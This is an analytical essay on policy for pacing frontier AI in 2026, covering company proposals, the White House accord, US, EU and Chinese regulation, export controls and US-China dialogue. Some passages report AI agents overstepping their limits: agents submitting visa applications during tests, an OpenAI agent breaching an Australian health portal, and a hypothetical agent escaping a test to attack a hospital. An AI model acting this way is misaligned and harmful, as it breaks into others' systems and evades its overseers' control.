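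The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same objection, and reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for 1 billion dollars over five years, or 200 million a year. That fee would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of 50 billion a year, and 20 per cent for one with 1 billion. The government could reduce this difference by exempting small developers or charging by size, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would still have to pay.

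A joint slowdown might also be profitable. A company that slows down alone loses customers to better models, but if all companies slow down, none loses customers this way, each spends less on training, and existing models keep their value for longer. For Amodei, one advantage of coordination is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. These benefits should make a pacing agreement easier to maintain than a pause by one company, but they also give courts a reason to suspect the companies' motives.

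Another complaint is that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and is named by Amodei as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative replies that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. These ties don't show that METR has been lenient, but a competitor could reasonably refuse to let METR judge both it and Anthropic. Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it. INPO's inspectors avoid some of this problem because they work for the whole nuclear industry.

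Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but do not want its makers to set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and argues that Amodei should have less power over the outcome.

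The critics may be right about Anthropic's interests and still be wrong about the danger, since a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. A better way to judge a rule is to ask whether it would still make sense if someone else designed and enforced it. Embedded evaluators meet that standard more easily than private limits on training do.

### The position in December 2026

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, and that the White House accord of September recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He proposes that any federal law on frontier AI should contain five elements:

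1. risk assessments;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing of the frontier.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile reply, gives more detail on the first two. A developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, whereas many current rules apply only at release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training as well as release if it found the risk unacceptable. These powers would provide the enforcement the companies lack, and developers who complied would not need an antitrust waiver.

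Hot Air argues that Anthropic and its associates would control the institutions that enforced such a law. Some of Amodei's other positions weaken this argument. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from making stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the law. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be more likely to ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits. Critics can still reply that strict rules burden smaller companies most.

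Amodei also reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model, known as pretraining, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Felstead cites METR's research, which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks, eightfold in one year and sixty-fourfold in two. Amodei hoped to gain one or two years. The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed.

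He still hopes that companies will influence each other without an agreement. He writes that he has asked new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Antitrust law does not prevent this kind of pressure. It probably works best for practices that demand little of a company, since a company would not give up months of progress to please a few job applicants.

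The evaluators have not received all the access they were promised. Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting them, but writes that they have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Governments refused weapons inspectors for a similar reason. Mowshowitz also doubts that the required risk assessments would stop a determined company, which could write one version for the law and follow another.

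The companies have no publicly known binding agreement to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to admit evaluators, but neither has promised the other anything about the pace of its research. If either company let its promise lapse, its rivals would have no legal claim. Google and SpaceXAI have offered only general support for pacing.

It is also less clear than before that Anthropic would want a full pause if everyone joined it. In June the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause by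 all relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

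## Governments as enforcers over their own AI companies

While a company that wants its rivals to slow down can only argue with them, sign an agreement or set an example, a government can order every developer in the country to stop, and it can fine, close or prosecute those that refuse. The United States, the European Union and China all have some powers of this kind over AI developers, but so far they have mostly used them to find out what companies are building, to control what models output to the public, or to keep AI away from foreign rivals.

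### What a state can do that a company cannot

Governments already control other dangerous industries before anything goes wrong. An American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design, and a utility needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor. A government could treat AI developers in the same way:

- require a licence to train or release a model above a certain size;
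- inspect a company's offices and data centres, or require outside audits;
- fine a company that breaks the rules;
- ban a model from sale or order its withdrawal;
- imprison executives for the worst violations.

Some of these powers already apply to AI companies. For example, anyone who wilfully breaks American export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Penalties can make up for imperfect inspection. In the stop-or-race game, suppose that racing alone is worth 12, so the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A regulator catches a racing company with probability *d* and then imposes a penalty *F*. Racing alone is now worth 12 − *dF*, while stopping together is worth 10, so a company will stop if its rival does, provided *dF* is greater than 2. It will also stop if its rival races, because racing together is then worth less than 0. A fine of 3 therefore works only if the regulator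 catches more than two cheats in three, while a penalty of 20, such as the loss of a licence, works if the regulator catches more than one in ten.

Under such a law, companies would not have to trust each other, because each could expect the regulator to stop its rivals. They also would not need an antitrust exemption. The law would bind newcomers too, who broke up many of the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied. Lawfare quotes Amodei asking for government action to "bind everyone" where companies face a collective action problem.

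However, officials may not know enough to write an effective law. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* pointed out that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models, and no specific legal limits on what a company could do with an AI that had helped to build itself. It still opposed such standards for the time being, citing doubts that policymakers could design them.

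### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The other two signers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

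Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
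4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord does not limit the speed of development. A company that took it seriously might delay a model to fix a fault its auditor found, but no clause requires the company to stop work while it does so. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so one company could pass an easier audit than another. The outside audit is still an improvement on the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme, in which companies assessed themselves.

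Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks it could still matter in court, writing in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If so, someone harmed by an unaudited model could argue that a careful developer would have had it audited.

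### What followed the accord

Five days after the signing, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027.

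At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group agreed on what Clayton called "a protocol and path" for making sure companies carry out the accord. It also commissioned the president's science and technology council to study the dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). That council is chaired by David Sacks, who had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wanted to.

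Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". His group is considering whether to make companies report dangerous incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). As an example, he cited the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted to the State Department during tests between May and August. He said that companies are responsible when their products break into other people's systems, but that the government should not hold back development.

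The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel companies to cooperate. It is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and lawyers expect it to demand documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He has warned that companies may use safety fears to obtain rules that keep out competitors, so he is unlikely to support a joint slowdown.

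The FTC could still give the accord some force. It has long treated a company's broken promise to the public as a deceptive practice. After Facebook broke its privacy promises, the FTC put the company under an order, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating it. A signatory that falsely claimed to have independent audits might face a similar case. But the FTC would only be enforcing honesty about the audits, so it couldn't stop a company that told the truth from racing.

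### The fate of a federal law

The United States has not enacted a federal law that limits frontier AI development, and domestic opposition has weakened even a modest attempt at federal oversight. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order that would have given the government 90 days to review new frontier models. After objections from the industry and from Sacks, he postponed it and signed a version with a 30-day review (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)). Companies take part in the review voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had disliked the earlier text because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

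Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published proposals for a federal law, as the advocacy group ARI notes in its own blueprint. Proposals can sound stricter than they are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each released three models a year, and CAISI tested one model at a time for four weeks, it would test 13 of the 15 and the other two would be released untested. Under a licence requirement, by contrast, a company has to wait until the regulator has finished.

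The new Congress may be more willing to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks this would be hard without weakening the bill.

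He is more hopeful about measures that already appeal to both parties, and about attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills. In one of his examples, Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they protect their models against theft by the Chinese government. RAND had judged such protection impossible for now, so a strict version would amount to a pause. A member of Congress who doesn't fear losing control of AI could still vote for it out of hostility to China.

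### The rules already on the books

The European Union and three American states have gone further than the federal government. The table compares three of their laws.

| Law | Main duties of a frontier developer | Largest fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is higher | Yes, in the EU |
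| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | 1 million dollars per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | No |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported when the risks were less clear. He now thinks transparency is not enough.

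For a company with annual revenue of 50 billion dollars, the largest European fine would be 1.5 billion dollars. California's largest fine for a single violation would equal about ten minutes of the company's revenue.

California's law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the state's attorney general could sue a company that promised in its framework to pause at some threshold and then carried on. This gives legal backing to promises like those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that expects to reach its threshold can rewrite the promise first.

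California and New York both nearly enacted stronger laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the ban was removed during negotiations with Governor Hochul.

Only the EU's law, among those in the table, could directly hold back a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses faces the same maximum fine of 3 per cent. If the company in the earlier example earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, withdrawing all its models would cost it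 10 billion dollars a year, while defying the Commission would cost 1.5 billion for each fine, so it might prefer to pay, at least for a while.

The Commission also relies on companies to tell it about incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty to report depends on how the definition of a serious incident is interpreted. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

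An American developer could also comply by keeping its best model out of Europe while still using it at home, even to build its successor. A ban on European sales would slow development only by reducing the revenue that funds it.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The American government has shown that it can take a frontier model away from its users overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners who worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone.

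The US Commerce Department used a law written for sensitive technology such as advanced chips. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says the main authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An "is informed" letter applies these controls to a single company without a new regulation or a vote in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

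It is uncertain whether the order would have survived in court. Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question and an AI model answers it. If not, the government could still control the transfer of a model's weights but would have less power over who may use the model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also examined the order's legal basis, when the government had not yet disclosed the text.

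The order ended before a court could settle the question. Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 28 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. OpenAI, which had received no order, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Sam Altman accepted the need for safety testing but did not like the government choosing his customers.

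Commerce issued the order because it feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to the letter described in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). It was not trying to slow the race. Anthropic could go on training new models, although the ban on access for foreign staff would probably have hampered its research if it had lasted. The government could use the same power to support a slowdown, because a company that cannot sell its newest model has less reason to hurry with the next.

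The government has also punished Anthropic for restricting how its models are used. In January 2026 the Defense Department cancelled a $200 million contract because the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and made a similar deal with OpenAI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that uses the newest models for such work has its own reasons to want better ones soon.

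### China's powers over its developers

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can order a company to suspend its service. The rules mostly govern content and require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to models that are not offered to the Chinese public, so they restrict training even less than the EU's law does.

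The Chinese government does not need a special AI law to stop a company. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 it removed the ride-hailing service Didi from app stores within days of its New York listing, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Neither company could count on a court to protect it. If Beijing decided to slow DeepSeek or Alibaba, it could probably do so faster than Washington could slow OpenAI.

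Chinese authorities, like American ones, have mainly wanted to protect a national asset. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, partly because the researchers might reveal secrets. Both governments therefore have enough power over their own companies to enforce a slowdown, if an agreement or their own fears gave them a reason to.

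### One national project instead of several

A government could also end the race at home by merging its developers. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Forethought, a research organisation, examined the idea the following month in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*

The first argument for merging the American companies is that they are close rivals. In Armstrong's model with full information, the leader can be no safer than its lead divided by its closest rival's enmity. Suppose that the leading American company is 0.03 ahead of another with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese developer with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.06. If the American companies merged, the Chinese developer would be the only rival, and the limit would rise to 0.2. A single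 project could also pool chips and researchers to lengthen the lead, and the government could guard one set of secrets more closely than five. An agreement with China would then need to cover only one American project.

China's response could cancel the gain. China might see a government project as a military one, merge its own developers and spend far more on them. If that cut the American lead from 0.2 to 0.05, the limit would fall to 0.05, slightly lower than when the American companies were racing each other. The merged American project might also move more slowly than the separate companies did, since it would have no competition at home. Forethought found it unclear whether a single project would make the race with China better or worse. It also found it unclear whether the project's secrets would be safer, since a single project would attract more determined spies.

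Forethought opposed merging mainly because it would give power to a few people. When several companies have similar models, they can expose each other's abuses, and the public can switch suppliers. Whoever controlled a single project would have no such competition and might use its AI to seize or keep power. In his policy essay, Amodei gives the related example of a fully automated drone army, which might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

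The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the value and limits of having several companies. Anthropic could refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance because it was a separate company, but the government found another supplier. In a single state-run project, any refusal would have to come from officials or employees.

A government that ran a national AI project would also have to regulate itself. The United States tried this with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress, worried about the conflict, abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the director of a national AI project asked for six months of extra testing, the request would go to the same officials who wanted to beat China.

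Supporters of a merger can reply that power is already concentrated, since a handful of executives make decisions that affect everyone and voters cannot remove them. The objection that a merger would concentrate power is strongest if the project is secret and answers only to the president. Courts, Congress and outside evaluators could reduce the danger, but they would have to keep up with a project designed to move fast.

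### Bargaining abroad and at home

A government that wanted to slow AI together with a rival would have to satisfy both the rival and people at home, such as legislators, generals and business interests. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game, with one level between governments and the other within each country. He called the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

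Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a common ceiling on AI capability, measured in months of progress beyond today's best American model. American domestic interests insist on at least three months, because companies want some return on the chips they bought. China's leadership will accept nothing above eight, because it fears the United States would reach a decisive system first. Both sides could therefore accept any ceiling between three and eight months. If the companies persuade Congress to insist on at least nine, no agreement is possible, even if both leaders would sign at six.

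In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote on it, or 67 if all of them do. By Wiblin's count, this would take at least 11 Republicans. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or a political promise, but the next president can easily drop it. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

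Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks its word because it cannot get its promise accepted at home, rather than because it wants to. The stop-or-race game leaves out the doubt this creates. China might believe that an American president sincerely wants to stop and still doubt that Congress, the courts and the companies would let it happen. Putnam's theory also implies that a leader with little domestic opposition can promise more. Xi Jinping does not have to win over an independent legislature, but he may still need the support of the army and the party, and foreigners find it hard to tell what either would accept.

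A small win-set can help a negotiator refuse a concession by saying that it would never pass at home. Trump could cite a hostile Senate to demand a higher ceiling. If both sides do this, they may fail to reach an agreement that each wanted.

Foreign negotiations can also make a policy possible at home. In Putnam's main example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Some people in each government already wanted their country's policy but could not get it through alone, and the other country's promise gave them a stronger case. An American president might similarly find it easier to restrain AI companies if China restrained its own, because the companies could no longer argue that a slowdown would give China the lead. About four in five Americans already want safety rules even if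 they slow development, according to polling that Wiblin cites.

Whether domestic regulation or an international agreement comes first could therefore matter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first. A government that already licenses and inspects its developers can show a rival that it could keep a promise to slow them down. But licensing laws will be harder to pass while its companies can point to an unrestrained rival abroad.

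## Summits and the United States–China dialogue on AI

A government's power over AI companies ends at its own border, so it needs diplomacy to slow down a foreign rival. Since 2023, dozens of governments have met at a series of AI summits, and the United States and China have held their own talks. No government has promised in either setting to develop AI more slowly.

### Four summits and what governments signed there

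Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep meeting and to study the risks together. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

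At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the safety commitments described earlier. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to work out when the risks from an advanced model would count as severe, for example because it could help terrorists make chemical weapons or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

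At the Paris summit in February 2025, the two powers reversed their earlier positions. China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement did not contain the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and neglected national security.

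The United States and China again signed the same summit declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits, and everything in it was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

| Summit | Main signatories | Notable absentees | What they promised |
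|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | To keep meeting and study the risks |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | To propose thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60, including China | US, Britain | To pursue inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80, including the US and China | None | To cooperate voluntarily on access and benefits |

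None of these texts is legally binding, and none gives signatories the right to inspect or punish one another. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, where they had to promise very little. That fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states readily accept agreements that require little of them. But the Paris statement would also have required almost nothing of the United States, which refused to sign it three weeks after Trump took office. A change of government can determine whether a country signs even when the text requires very little.

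### The Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two governments held no second session while Biden was president.

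In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their written accounts of the meeting, and both added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement required no change in American policy, because the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear strategy and had been urging China and Russia to match it. The two leaders also set up no way to check compliance. A state could hardly let a rival's inspectors examine the software in its nuclear command centres without revealing how to disable those centres. The promise is still fairly credible, since neither leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. A promise to stop racing would need inspection to be as credible.

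### The agreement of September 2026

After Lima, the two governments next took up AI in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to hold a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the session had taken place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At these talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

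On 25 September the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They then described the agreement differently. The American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026), as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

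China's foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and did not confirm that Xi had agreed to the new term. It said only that China "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports. The name itself matters little, but if the governments' accounts differ over something both leaders supposedly accepted in person, outsiders have reason to be careful with any claim that only one government makes.

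The two governments' versions are similar in substance, partly because both contain so little detail. Each government committed to talking and opening a channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither defined an incident or explained what a warning should contain.

It is unclear when the channel began to work, or whether it has. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already running. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up.

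### What the November round produced

When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the next meeting, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On the American side, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither topic.

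Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

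Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own and that a human should always be involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. Such an agreement would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

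However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* observes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account did not mention limits on military systems. Bessent did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* distinguishes between a commander who approves a whole operation and leaves the targets to an AI, and one who must confirm each strike. The Lima statement was narrower but better documented, because both governments had written it down.

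The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session of the formal dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Neither government appears to have published a record of the session, and it is unclear whether it took place. In December the South China Morning Post described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear, and said Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen (The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). The officials may have met privately, but the public record for November consists of remarks by American officials and a general sentence from Xi.

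### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China would see an attack from the United States and wouldn't know whether anyone had ordered it. A warning that the agent had escaped by accident might stop China from retaliating. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country is a likely reason to use the channel.

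Getting such a warning to Beijing in time would take several steps:

1. The company notices the escape and reports it to its own government.
2. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other side.
3. Technical staff pass on enough information for their counterparts to identify the agent and stop it.
4. If nuclear command systems or similarly vital infrastructure are involved, the leaders speak to each other directly.

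The first step depends on domestic law. Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. No American federal law requires this yet, though California has such a rule. China already makes companies report serious cybersecurity incidents, but Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, still called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

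Without such rules, a government may have no information to pass on. According to Chinese state television, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but OpenAI did not discover the breach until a review in August and did not email the Australian authorities until 10 September. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have carried no warning for nearly three months, because nobody in Washington knew about the breach either. A reporting law would have helped only after the August review, since OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed.

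The two governments also need a threshold for incidents, because if it is too low, the staff will face a stream of minor faults and may miss a serious one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction matters for deciding how to respond, but a victim often can't tell which kind of incident it faces. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

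How much China can learn from a warning channel depends on how reliably the United States uses it. Suppose China initially sees a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion is deliberate, and the United States promptly reports 90 per cent of accidents but also falsely reports 10 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A report of an accident would then lower China's estimate to about 3 per cent, while silence would raise it to 69 per cent. If the United States reported only 30 per cent of accidents, silence would raise the estimate only to 24 per cent.

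If the channel works well, China will come to expect a warning after every accident, and it will be more suspicious when none arrives because a company failed to notice the accident. The governments could reduce this danger by letting the victim start the exchange, so that China could ask about an intrusion before drawing conclusions from American silence.

A useful warning would also reveal secrets. To show that an intrusion was an accident, the United States might have to say which model was responsible, how it got out of its test environment and which weakness it exploited. China would have to admit which of its systems had failed. Each could use what it learned to build better weapons, a problem similar to the one arms inspectors face. Chan suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its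 survival will depend on how well the two governments protect what they share.

One side may also not answer when the other calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. An AI channel staffed by engineers may be easier to keep open than a line between ministers, because answering it does not look like a political concession.

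### A warning system is not a limit

The obvious precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments had no fast and direct way to communicate. In June 1963 they signed an agreement to create one, and it opened that August. It was an encrypted telegraph line, though people remember it as a red telephone.

The hotline was useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and not joining the war. But the hotline did not limit the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the line opened and about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

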